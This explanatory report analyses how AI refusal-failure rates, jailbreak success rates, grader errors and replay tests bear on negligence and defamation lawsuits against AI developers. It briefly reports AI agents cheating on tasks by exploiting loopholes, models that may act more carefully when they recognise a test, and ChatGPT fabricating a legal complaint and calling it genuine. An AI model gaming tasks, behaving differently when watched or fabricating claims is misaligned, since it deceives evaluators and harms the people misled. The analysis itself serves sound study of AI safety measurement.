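Developers will cite the Walters decision in later cases, but it is a weak precedent. It came from a trial court, and the first ground alone would have been enough to dispose of the case. Riehl realized within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Walters disputed that Riehl had never believed it, citing testimony in which Riehl called the output "very convincing", but nobody disputed that he soon learned the truth. Walters also did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who described the company's efforts as industry-leading. Goldman, a law professor,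 thought the suit was so poor that courts could learn only a limited amount from the opinion.

The objection about strict liability is also stronger in defamation than elsewhere. In Gertz v. Robert Welch (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the First Amendment bars states from imposing liability for defamation without fault. A theory that amounts to strict liability therefore fails in a defamation case. In a suit over a physical injury, the objection may mean only that the claimant should have relied on product liability instead.

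OpenAI's warnings would help it less in many refusal-failure cases. A false accusation harms someone's reputation only if people believe it, so a notice that ChatGPT makes mistakes reduces the danger. But instructions for violence are dangerous because they are accurate. A notice about errors will not deter a user who wants them, and the victim of the violence never sees it. Warnings are more relevant when someone follows bad medical advice and is hurt, although a general notice may not be enough for a person who is ill or in distress.

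Musser and colleagues argue that even in defamation, a disclaimer should be only one of several considerations. OpenAI advertised GPT-4 for its "greater accuracy". ChatGPT told Riehl that it could not read documents online, but then said that it could read his, and later described the complaint it had invented as "genuine". Inforrm suggests that disclaimers may carry less weight as people come to trust AI more.

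### Low failure rates and industry custom

Developers also compare themselves with the rest of the industry to show that they were careful. Gibson Dunn, one of the law firms that defended OpenAI against Walters, says the company was not even negligent because it "leads the industry" in reducing the risk of hallucinations. A developer could make the same argument in a refusal-failure case by showing that its model fails less often than its competitors'. This evidence is relevant because it is difficult to call a 5% failure rate careless if several capable companies have tried hard to get below it and none has succeeded.

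But even the best company in an industry may not have been careful enough. Goldman points out that because OpenAI is dominant enough to practically set the industry standard, it will probably always meet that standard, while smaller companies with fewer resources may not.

Courts dealt with a similar problem in The T.J. Hooper (1932), in which two tugs towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast each lost a barge in a gale. Radio weather forecasts would have led the tugs to take shelter, but neither had a working radio. Few tug companies supplied them. Judge Learned Hand still held that the tugs were unseaworthy, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. Industry custom is evidence of reasonable care, but courts decide what care requires.

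Under the Hand formula, even a leading developer could be negligent. Suppose its model fails on 1% of 80,000 relevant requests, while its competitors' models fail on 5%. A safeguard that cut the rate to 0.2% would prevent 640 harmful answers. At the injury rate and average loss in the earlier example, this would avoid $320,000 in expected losses. If the safeguard cost $100,000, leaving it out would be negligent, even though the model already failed only a fifth as often as the others.

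Custom has more influence in defamation law. OpenAI argued in its brief, quoted by Musser and colleagues, that the negligence standard in defamation cases is largely "set by the profession itself", and the Georgia court likewise asked what members of OpenAI's profession normally do. A developer that leads its industry therefore has a better defense against a defamation plaintiff like Walters than against someone with a physical injury.

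A low average can also hide a high failure rate in a dangerous category. Suppose 200 out of 10,000 test requests concern self-harm. A model fails on 25% of those and on 0.5% of the rest, making 50 + 49 = 99 failures, or about 1% overall. A competitor's model fails on 2% of requests in every category. The first developer can truthfully say that its model's overall failure rate is about half its competitor's, but its model is more than 12 times as likely to fail on self-harm requests.

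### Differences between developers

Every model fails sometimes, but failure rates can differ greatly between models. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by exploiting a loophole to get a high score without doing the work. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives the results across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

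Cheating on a task is not a refusal failure, so these figures do not show which company's model is most likely to give a user a harmful answer. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* also includes jailbreak tests, which measure the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against helping with chemical or biological weapons. For two models released in November 2026, the gap depends heavily on the test:

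| Test | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon | Neon's rate relative to Astra's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on tasks | 0.8% | 8.0% | 10 times |
| Chemical weapons jailbreaks | 1.4% | 5.7% | 4.1 times |
| Biological weapons jailbreaks | 2.9% | 6.2% | 2.1 times |

A court that used the cheating results to compare how careful the two companies were about refusing harmful requests would greatly exaggerate the difference. But the jailbreak results still limit what a developer can excuse as unavoidable. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November, attackers succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant of 24 models and in 11.4% against the least resistant. The developer of the least resistant model would have to explain why it failed 38 times as often as the most resistant one, since the fact that every model fails would not account for the gap. It might answer that its model was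 smaller or that stronger safeguards would have made the model much less useful.

### Requiring a specific design choice

Musser and colleagues, from a technology law clinic at New York University, submitted their brief to the Georgia court in support of neither side. They thought OpenAI's position would give AI companies near-total immunity from defamation suits, whereas Walters's would make it negligent to release any model at all. They proposed requiring claimants to identify something specific and unreasonably risky that the company did or failed to do.

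For decisions made before release, they borrow from product liability law. The claimant would have to identify a reasonable alternative design, such as a different way of training the model, that was technically feasible and marketable when the company designed the product. The claimant would also have to show that this alternative would have prevented the harmful output. For decisions made after release, they compare the developer to an employer supervising its staff. A company might be negligent if it failed to filter outputs it could have filtered, or to cut off users who were clearly abusing the service. If a user deliberately got around the filters, as in a jailbreak, they would ask whether the company could realistically have controlled the output despite the attack.

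They also describe how a company could act with actual malice. In 2023 an Australian mayor threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT generated a false claim that he had been convicted of bribery, and OpenAI began filtering out the claim. They argue that a court should be willing to find actual malice if a company that can filter out such a claim ignores a credible complaint and its model keeps repeating the same falsehood.

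Under this proposal, a careful company would not be liable just for knowing that its model fails, which answers the developers' main argument. The proposal also makes failure rates more useful to claimants. In the recorded case, the 5% rate proves little by itself, but a test showing that a particular safeguard would have cut it to 1% is evidence that a better design existed. The claimant would still have to address the safeguard's cost and whether its absence caused the harm. The Raine family alleges that OpenAI replaced a rule requiring ChatGPT to refuse discussions of self-harm, which is the kind of specific decision a claimant would need to identify under the proposal.

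The main drawback of requiring claimants to identify a specific design choice is expense. Musser and colleagues acknowledge that claimants may need experts to testify about how the industry designs its models. Much of the relevant evidence is also inside the company, so a court that imposed the requirement at the first complaint could end a case before the claimant could find such a choice. The requirement is fairer once the claimant has seen the developer's records.

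### Later defamation cases

In July 2026, a Delaware court declined to follow *Walters* in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. The activist Robert Starbuck alleges that Google's AI tools invented serious accusations against him, including that he had committed sexual assault and had a criminal record. He says he complained publicly in December 2023 and February 2024, and that Google's legal department received his letters on July 31 and August 12, 2025. All 22 statements he is suing over came after those letters.

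Google asked the court to dismiss the case, partly because it warns users that its AI makes mistakes. The court refused, noting that Walters had lost only after both sides had gathered evidence, while nothing in Starbuck's complaint showed which warnings users had seen. It also thought the letters could support a finding of actual malice if they identified the same falsehoods and the people responsible at Google did nothing.

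The decision is little guide to whether Starbuck will win, because Delaware requires only that success be possible at this stage and the court had not seen the letters. The court even credited Starbuck's allegation that Google's AI had admitted to a deliberate bias against him, although Google said that manipulative prompts had produced the admission. Still, the letters' role fits the distinction between general and specific knowledge. Google could learn from a letter which statements about Starbuck were false, whereas an average error rate would show only that some statements about some people were false.

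Another suit against Google avoids one of the weaknesses in Walters. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* describes a claim by LTL LED, which alleges that customers canceled contracts after a Google tool falsely said Minnesota's attorney general had sued the company. LTL LED is seeking more than $100 million. A federal court sent the case back to Minnesota state court in January 2026 without deciding whether Google was at fault.

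In Germany, a Munich court temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims about two publishers in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. The publishers had already demanded that Google stop. *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (Moody, 2026) reports that the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements. German courts can issue such an order without finding that a company was careless, so the developers' argument about fault would not have protected Google in this case.

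## Whether the measured rate applies to the incident

All four positions depend on a failure rate that fits the situation where the harm occurred. Even people who think a rate can never establish fault on its own may accept it as supporting evidence if it is relevant to the incident. In the recorded case, the model answered 5% of "such requests" harmfully, and the two sides will probably disagree about which requests count.

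### The reference class problem

Applying a rate to one event requires choosing a group of events to take the rate from, which philosophers call the reference class. Every event belongs to many such groups, and their rates can differ. The Blue Bus Company runs 75% of the buses on its route, but it might run 40% of the buses after midnight and 90% of the northbound ones. If a northbound bus hit the pedestrian after midnight, it belongs to all three groups and all three figures are accurate, but only the 75% and 90% figures would support a verdict against the company.

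Suppose the person in the recorded case asked about medication, in Spanish, late in a long conversation on the developer's own app. The model's failure rate in tests might be 5% for harmful requests in general, 2% for questions about medication, 8% for requests in Spanish, 15% late in long conversations and 0.5% on the app. The claimant would quote the 15% and the developer the 0.5%, and both figures would be accurate.

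A narrower group of tests can match the incident more closely, but it contains fewer tests. Suppose the developer ran only 20 tests with Spanish questions about medication late in long conversations on the app, and the model failed two. The rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 32%. Narrowing the group further eventually leaves only the disputed conversation, which is one failure in one trial. Someone also has to judge which features affect whether the model fails. The language of a request might well matter and the day of the week probably doesn't, but the rates alone can't settle this.

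The right group also depends on what the claimant is trying to prove. A decision to release a model affects everyone who will use it, so a court assessing that decision can reasonably average over all the requests the developer should have expected. To decide whether a missing safeguard caused one answer, the court needs a rate for conversations like the one that produced it. The reference class problem is therefore less serious for people who argue that the release itself was the fault, though they still face it when they have to prove causation.

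A single model name can also cover several versions with different failure rates. In August 2026 OpenAI published scores for successive versions of GPT-5.5 Instant on a difficult self-harm test. The original version failed 15.6% of the time, the May update 12.5% and the June update 6.3%. Two people who used "GPT-5.5 Instant" a few weeks apart could have faced quite different risks.

### What testers want to estimate

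Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish an estimate, such as an attack success rate, from the estimand, the quantity the testers want to estimate. To define an estimand, testers have to decide what counts as a harmful answer, which requests the result should cover, what the attacker knows and can do, and how to combine several attempts at the same request.

Two rates can differ because they estimate different things. The paper compares this to a medical trial that sets survival after two years on a new treatment against survival after three years on the old one. Enrolling more patients wouldn't make that comparison valid. Even when two tests estimate comparable quantities, either estimate can be inaccurate if the testers choose poor prompts or a poor judge.

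In a lawsuit, the relevant quantity might be the chance that one version of a model, with the safeguards its users actually had, would give a harmful answer to a distressed teenager who asked once. A developer choosing between two training methods has little reason to measure that chance, so its test may be good for comparing the methods without providing the estimate the court needs.

### One attempt and best of many

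An attack success rate measures the share of harmful goals the attacker achieves, rather than the share of attempts that work. If the attacker gets many attempts at each goal and needs only one success, the rate can be far higher than the chance that a single attempt works.

Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a well-known comparison of two jailbreak methods by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues. For one method, the researchers collected eight answers under each of 49 settings, or 392 answers per prompt, and used a program to pick out the most harmful-looking one for the judge. For the other method they collected a single answer. The first method scored 89% and the second 31%, and Huang's team concluded that the first was more effective. But if a model has a probability p of answering a given prompt harmfully, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer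 in K attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

With p at 1% and K at 392, the probability of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%, so a model that refuses a request 99 times out of 100 would almost always count as having failed on it.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much repetition could achieve without any jailbreak. They used Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, so the result illustrates a point about method but is no guide to current models. Another team had given the model 160 supposedly harmful prompts once each and recorded a success rate of 31%. Chouldechova's team sent each prompt 50 times, with the randomness of the model's answers set high, and got at least one success on 83% of the prompts. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the other team's study had scored 88%, and most of the rest scored below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the comparison is approximate,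 but much of the success that seemed to come from the attackers' skill may have come from repeated attempts.

The formula applies to one prompt at a time, so it can give the wrong answer when used with a published one-attempt rate averaged over many prompts. Suppose that average is 1%. If the model fails 1% of the time on every prompt, 392 attempts at each prompt will produce a failure on 98% of them. If it always fails on one prompt in a hundred and never on the rest, 392 attempts will still produce a failure on only 1% of prompts. The same uncertainty affects current models. Gray Swan measured a 1.4% chance that a single jailbreak attempt would get help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra. If that chance were the same for every request, fifty attempts would succeed 51% of the time. If it came from a few requests that always work, fifty attempts would succeed hardly more often than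 one. A court would need the results for each prompt to tell which case applies.

Some developers measure the effect of repetition directly. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI plotted how often the model avoided unsafe assistance on every attempt as the number of attempts grew. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns that when an attacker has many attempts, the grader also has to be reliable across all of them. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, it will report at least one "failure" in about 40% of batches of 50 such answers.

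K should be the number of attempts made in the incident. If a person asked only once, the one-attempt rate applies, and a best-of-392 figure would greatly exaggerate the risk. The higher figure is more relevant if the victim was a third party and the user was a determined attacker.

### Requests that were not harmful

The 160 prompts in the Llama 2 experiment came from a study by Junjie Chu and colleagues, who wrote ten for each of 16 activities that AI companies' usage policies restrict. Some models answered a very high proportion of them without any jailbreak, reaching 80–94% in categories such as adult content.

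Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found that many were innocuous. One was a request for tips on using adult dating apps, and another was a question about how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Answering these would not violate the companies' policies under any reasonable reading. Chu and colleagues had reported that jailbreaks in the political activities category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit prohibition. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that a helpful answer would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts in that category. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable.

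When a model rarely fails, flawed prompts can account for most of the failures a test records. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 prompts in a test are harmless, and the model answers all of them. If the test counts those answers as failures and the model fails on 1% of the 800 harmful prompts, the test records 208 failures, a rate of 20.8%. The developer in a lawsuit would want the court to see the prompts as well as the percentage. So would a claimant whose request was plainly dangerous, because the claim depends on the model's record on such requests.

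### Errors by the judge

A test can use the right prompts and still give the wrong rate if its judge makes mistakes. For a test with one attempt per prompt, Chouldechova and colleagues show how the mistakes change the expected result:

measured rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Here, *a* is the true failure rate. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of harmful answers that the judge marks as harmful. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of harmless answers that it marks as harmful.

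Suppose the true failure rate is 1%, the TPR is 90% and the FPR is 5%. Then the measured rate is:

0.90 × 1% + 0.05 × 99% = 0.90% + 4.95% = 5.85%

Out of 10,000 answers, 100 are harmful, and the judge catches 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. The test reports 585 failures, and 85% of them are false alarms. A model that fails 1% of the time would appear to fail almost 6% of the time, even though the judge is right about 95% of the answers.

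If the judge's error rates are known, a statistician can reverse the calculation by subtracting the FPR from the measured rate and dividing by TPR − FPR. In this case, (5.85% − 5%) / 0.85 gives the true rate of 1%. When failures are rare, a small error in the FPR can change the result substantially. If the FPR were really 5.5%, the same measured rate would imply a true rate of only about 0.4%. The correction also assumes that the judge is equally accurate on every model.

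That assumption often fails. In an example from the paper, two models each truly fail half the time, and a judge correctly scores 80% of each model's answers. But the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each model, so their measured failure rates are 60% and 46%. The paper also describes a real study in which a rule-based judge scored a jailbreak at 24% on Anthropic's Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT scored it at 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet. A claimant could call either model the more dangerous one, depending on which judge's scores they used.

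OpenAI has found errors of this kind in its own tests. GPT-5.2 Instant scored worse than its predecessor at resisting jailbreaks, and OpenAI traced some of the apparent failures to the grader.

### Why OpenAI's benchmarks are deliberately hard

OpenAI's main refusal tests, called Production Benchmarks, use conversations that reflect real ChatGPT use. OpenAI chose difficult ones, built around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, so the resulting error rates are, as OpenAI puts it, "not representative of average production traffic".

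Testers choose difficult prompts because near-perfect scores on the older tests can no longer show whether one model is safer than another or what still needs work. But selecting difficult prompts raises the failure rate. In its tests of GPT-5.2, OpenAI removed the jailbreak prompts that all its models, including the older GPT-4o, had consistently handled safely. If a model fails on 30 out of 1,000 prompts, and testers remove 900 on which no model ever fails, its failure rate rises from 3% to 30% without any change in the model.

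OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes its tests as closer to a "worst case". Typically, the new model has to write the next reply in a very long conversation where an earlier model has already behaved badly. These tests may be a better reference class than ordinary traffic for a person who spent weeks in a conversation that had already gone wrong, though someone who asks a chatbot one question is in a very different position. Raine's family makes a similar point by contrasting GPT-4o's 100% on single questions with its 73.5% in longer conversations.

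### Rates from real traffic

Developers can also estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports a first attempt at this. Before releasing the model, OpenAI took a broadly representative set of users' conversations with its predecessor and removed identifying details. It then had the new model rewrite the last reply in each conversation and graded the results automatically. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of the new model's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, so about 47 in 100,000 would violate it.

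By July, OpenAI had changed the method substantially, and it estimated that 8.6 in every 100,000 of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies would violate the harassment policy. That is about four-fifths lower than the March estimate, but because the method changed, the difference doesn't show that harassment fell by that much. For disallowed sexual content, the estimate was 0.07%, while on the hard benchmark GPT-5.6 Sol failed 5.2% of the time in that category, about 74 times as often. Both figures are for the model without its outer safeguards. A claimant who presented the 5.2% as the risk in an ordinary conversation would greatly overstate it.

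The developer would make the opposite mistake by presenting the traffic rate as the risk to a vulnerable user. OpenAI estimated that 0.02% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies would break its rules on mental health. Most people are not in a mental health crisis when they use ChatGPT, and the total includes their conversations. If all the failures occurred in replies to people in distress, and those made up 1% of replies, the failure rate for them would be 2%. If they made up only 0.1% of replies, it would be 20%. The traffic rate is the right one for estimating how many failures a release will produce, but a court may learn very little from it about the person who was hurt.

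Rare failures are also hard to count. If an automatic grader wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would record ten false alarms per 100,000 replies, more than the 8.6 per 100,000 that OpenAI estimated for harassment. OpenAI acknowledges that its automatic labels may be imprecise for rare behavior. It checked the method by simulating GPT-5.5, whose actual rates it knew, and the simulated rates were typically within a factor of about 1.2 of the actual ones. That check supports the simulation, but it would not reveal errors the grader makes on both real and simulated replies.

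OpenAI's simulation used only text conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve its models. The new model rewrites only the last reply, so the simulation can't show what would have happened if that model had written every reply.

Measurements from live use avoid some of these problems. When OpenAI tried GPT-5.1 Instant on a small share of its users, the model seemed slightly better on mental health than the October version of GPT-5, although it had scored slightly worse on the hard benchmark. OpenAI had little statistical confidence in the live result because bad answers were very rare and the trial was small. Still, the two kinds of test can give different results, because a model can get worse on difficult cases while getting better on average.

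### Figures from the latest models

OpenAI's documents from the second half of 2026 give scores for several kinds of request, and each failure rate below is 100% minus the published score. The figure for GPT-6 Sol, which paying ChatGPT users received on October 7, comes from *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report by 鲍 on the system card.

| Model | Test | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
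| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | Self-harm, with a simulated user | 14.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | Self-harm, difficult conversations | 6.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Jailbreaks seeking help with cyberattacks | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Severe biological and chemical threats | 2.0% |

The 14.4% failure rate is the most relevant to a long conversation with someone at risk. A program plays the user and responds to what the model writes, so the conversation can deteriorate as a real one might. But OpenAI designed the simulated users to be adversarial, which most people in distress are not. It is also unclear whether the rate is per conversation or per message. OpenAI writes that it checks whether any reply in a conversation breaks its policy, but defines the score as the share of messages that comply. If the rate is per conversation, 14.4% is the chance that a conversation contains at least one bad reply. If it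 is per message and the failures are independent, that chance is 79% for a conversation with ten replies.

The 6.6% comes from OpenAI's hard benchmark, so it can be used to compare the August version with other models on the same difficult conversations, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary person who mentions self-harm will get a harmful answer.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the cyberattack jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence that the newer model is harder to jailbreak, and it could matter to a company whose attacker had used ChatGPT. It is almost irrelevant to a user who never tried to jailbreak anything. GPT-6 Astra's 2.0% failure rate on requests for help with severe biological or chemical threats also has little relevance to ordinary conversations, since few people make such requests. 鲍 reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed 4.6%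 of the time on the same test.

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), by the blogger Mowshowitz, notes that OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance get worse during this model generation and adjusted the conditions under which the models refuse high-risk requests. A rate measured before the adjustment would not describe the model released to the public.

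Such a change can be large. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the outside biosecurity organization SecureBio describes asking the model for help with evading biological screening. With OpenAI's external filters turned off, an early variant rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with the full production safeguards refused throughout. The early result shows that the model then depended heavily on its filters, and OpenAI knew this before release, but the result doesn't show that a member of the public could have obtained the same help.

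### Which side the errors favor

The measured rate can overstate how dangerous the model was for the person concerned, which helps the claimant. This happens when the test uses deliberately hard prompts, includes harmless requests, counts a prompt as a failure if any one of many attempts succeeds, or leaves out the product's safeguards. It also happens when the grader marks harmless answers as harmful. The rate can understate the danger, which helps the developer, when the grader misses harmful answers, when the test uses single questions although the injury followed a long conversation, or when an average over all traffic hides a higher risk to a small group.

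Two other errors could make a published failure rate too low, which would favor developers. Half the prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra resembled attacks the model had trained on, and the other half came from an attacker program that had supplied no training data. The overall score may therefore overstate the model's resistance to new attacks. Models can also recognize when they are being tested, and according to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. If a model is more careful when it recognizes a test, it will fail more often in real use than the published rate suggests.

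However, an error that raises the measured failure rate can hurt the claimant when the argument depends on comparing two rates. In the earlier doubled-risk example, the released model failed on 5% of requests and a safer version on 2%, so the safeguards would have prevented 60% of the failures. If those are the true rates and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, the measured rates are 9.25% and 6.70%. The formula then gives (9.25 − 6.70)/9.25, or 28%, which puts the claimant below the 50% threshold because the judge labeled some harmless answers as harmful. These false positives also make a careless developer's failure rate look closer to those of its careful competitors.

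Missed failures don't distort this calculation if the judge misses the same share for both versions. A judge that never raised a false alarm but caught only half the harmful answers would measure 2.5% and 1%, which still gives 60%. Missed failures do affect the Hand formula, because it uses the difference between the two rates. The judge with many false alarms measures a difference of 2.55 percentage points, close to the true 3, while the one that misses half the failures measures only 1.5. False alarms are therefore the bigger problem for a claimant trying to prove causation, even though they raise the measured failure rate, and missed failures are the bigger problem for one trying to prove that a safeguard was worth its cost.

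## What evidence about the single incident adds

A claimant who relies on a general failure rate also needs evidence from the incident to make a case about one output. That evidence can come from the conversation, the model version and its system prompt, automated flags on the account, complaints about the user, and the developer's response to them.

Doe v. OpenAI, which an anonymous woman filed in San Francisco in April 2026, involves all of these. Doe alleges that her former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, used GPT-4o until he believed he had discovered a cure for sleep apnea and that powerful people were watching him. After she left him, the model allegedly wrote dozens of clinical-looking reports that portrayed her as abusive, and he sent them to her family, friends and colleagues. He later threatened her, and in January 2026 he was under arrest on charges that included communicating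 bomb threats.

### The transcript and the model's settings

A transcript can prove which model gave an answer and what the user had asked. It also helps a court decide whether the answer contributed to the injury, since the court can compare the answer with what the user did next. The transcript doesn't show what anyone at the company knew, because chatbots normally answer without an employee reading the conversation.

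Doe sued without a full transcript. Doe (2026) explains in *Declaration of Jane Doe* that she knew about many of the chats because her former boyfriend sent them to her or copied her on emails to OpenAI. He chose what to send, so she may not have seen conversations in which ChatGPT disagreed with him.

Two sides in a lawsuit can present the same logs very differently, even when the logs are complete. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and survivors and the provincial government are suing OpenAI for negligence. On December 3 a federal court in California ordered the release of most of the shooter's ChatGPT conversations, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI accuses the claimants of quoting the conversations selectively. It says ChatGPT refused her requests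 more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times, as IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) reports.

A refusal rate can be calculated from the 1,800 refusals only if OpenAI also gives the number of harmful answers. If there were 20, ChatGPT refused about 99% of the time, and if there were 600, it refused only 75% of the time. In either case, a single harmful answer might be enough to cause an injury. The refusals could also hurt OpenAI on the question of notice, because an account with so many refusals is unusual, and a careful company might have looked at it.

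The model version and system prompt help show which test results apply to the incident. They also reveal choices the developer made, which can be evidence of how much care it took. Doe alleges that OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required its models to reject a user's false premises, and that the company had dropped this rule by the time it released GPT-4o. If true, that specific decision could explain the answers her former boyfriend received. Like the Raine family, she would still have to show that the model would have followed the old rule.

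### Warnings about one user

Doe alleges that OpenAI deactivated the man's account on August 28, 2025, for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. He appealed, and OpenAI told him the same day that it had carefully reviewed the account and was upholding its decision. The next day it apologized, said the deactivation had been a mistake and restored his access. Within days he emailed OpenAI a link to a ChatGPT report that scored Doe's behavior and gave her full name. On November 13 Doe wrote to OpenAI, identified him as her stalker and asked for a permanent ban. OpenAI replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling", and she says she heard nothing more.

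A developer that knows its model fails on 5% of requests knows that some users will receive harmful answers. If Doe is right, OpenAI knew which user might be dangerous and, since at least November, who was in danger. This knowledge affects what reasonable care requires, because acting against one account costs little. Suppose suspending an account costs $500, including the loss to the user if the suspicion is wrong, and there is a 5% chance that the user will cause $100,000 in harm if the account stays open. The expected harm without a suspension is $5,000, ten times the cost of suspending the account.

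One of Doe's claims is negligent entrustment, which means giving something to a person likely to use it dangerously, such as lending a car to someone who is drunk. The alleged fault is letting this man keep using ChatGPT, so she can make the claim without showing how often the model fails for other people.

Her evidence of what OpenAI knew varies in strength. An automated flag is specific to one account, but most flags may be false alarms when dangerous users are rare. Suppose 100 of ten million users are dangerous, and a flagging system catches 90 of them but also flags one in 10,000 of the others. It will flag about 1,000 harmless users, so only 90 of the 1,090 flagged users, or about 8%, are dangerous. A flag gives the company a reason to review the account, and what the company knew then depends on what the reviewer found.

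Nathan Mubasher, a lawyer quoted in Daily Journal's *Lawsuit claims OpenAI model fueled man's violent breakdown*, calls the reinstatement a decision by "a human being with full information" and says this makes it harder to defend. How much information the reviewer had is still uncertain. Doe writes that the account contained conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation", but her evidence for the titles is a screenshot the man sent her around September 25, almost four weeks after the reinstatement. The law professor Eugene Volokh, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), guesses that the second title refers to the man's theory that sleep apnea in pregnant women suffocates fetuses. The complaint's list of the man's files supports that reading, because one file has almost the same title.

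Doe's own email is better evidence of notice than the flag, which concerned weapons. The email named the user and the victim and described the kind of harm that she says continued. OpenAI's reply shows that it received the email. The email can't prove what OpenAI knew during the months of harassment before November 13, but the explicit threats she describes came afterward, between December 30 and January 6.

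In an emergency order on April 13, the court in Doe's case required OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a hearing on May 6 and to give Doe's lawyers his chat logs by April 17, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI said it had already suspended the account on April 8. The order was meant to prevent further harm and did not decide whether OpenAI had been careless in 2025.

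Doe would also have to prove that a lasting ban would have protected her. The man might have opened another account, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did after OpenAI banned her in June 2025, or switched to another company's chatbot. Testing the model can't show what he would have done after a ban.

### The Florida State University shooting

According to Law360, OpenAI argues in the Florida State University case that it could not have known what the man accused of killing two people was planning. Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in the attack, argues in her complaint that the man's conversations with ChatGPT, taken together, would have led "any thinking human" to see that he was planning violence. She alleges that ChatGPT identified his guns from photographs and explained how to use them, but also that it failed to recognize the threat and that OpenAI should have designed it to alert a person.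 That last claim concerns what OpenAI should have known, so it is weaker evidence of actual knowledge than Doe's allegation that employees reviewed an account and answered a victim's email.

In the Florida case, prosecutors reviewed the chat logs before the state's attorney general announced a criminal investigation, according to Claims Journal (2026). The logs could show that the warning signs were obvious, but only to someone who read them. Whether OpenAI should have had a system to bring them to an employee's attention is a question of reasonable care. The relevant rate would be how often such a system misses dangerous conversations, which refusal tests don't measure.

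ChatGPT's answers in the FSU shooting case might not count as refusal failures. According to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, OpenAI says ChatGPT gave factual responses using publicly available information and did not encourage illegal activity. A test that grades each answer separately might pass them all, even if the conversations as a whole were alarming. A low failure rate on such a test would then be poor evidence that the model was safe in conversations like these.

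### Replaying the conversation

A developer can often investigate a harmful output with a replay test. The tester loads the version of the model that the injured person used, with the original system prompt, and gives it the recorded conversation up to the disputed answer so that it generates a new one. Because models generate answers partly at random, the tester has to repeat this many times.

Suppose the model gives a harmful answer in 40 out of 200 replays, or 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 15% to 26%. The tester then adds the safeguard that the claimant says the developer carelessly left out, and two out of 200 answers are harmful, or 1%, with an interval from about 0.1% to 3.6%. By the earlier formula, (p − q)/p, the safeguard removes (20 − 1)/20, or 95%, of the risk of a harmful answer in this conversation. Allowing for chance in both sets of replays, the figure is roughly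 between 80% and 99%, well above the civil threshold.

Applying the formula to a general test gives an average that may be wrong for any one failure. Replaying the injured person's conversation avoids this problem because every answer is a response to that conversation. With only 200 answers per version, people can also read them all instead of relying on an automated judge.

A filter that checks an answer after the model has written it can be tested even more directly, by running it on the harmful answer in the transcript. If it reliably blocks that answer, it would have stopped the user from seeing it. Safeguards that change how the model writes, such as extra training or a new system prompt, require repeated replays.

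Replays can also help when no log shows which model wrote a harmful text, provided that the user's prompt survives. In the earlier example, model A received 80,000 relevant requests and its competitors received 10,000, and model A was the source of 80% of the harmful texts. Suppose there is only one competitor, and replays of this prompt produce harmful answers 2% of the time from model A and 40% of the time from the competitor. If each model was as likely to receive this prompt as its share of requests suggests, the odds that model A wrote the text are:

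(80,000/10,000) × (2/40) = 8 × 0.05 = 0.4 to 1

The probability that model A produced this text is about 29%. Evidence about one prompt has made the competitor the more likely source, even though model A produces most of the harmful texts.

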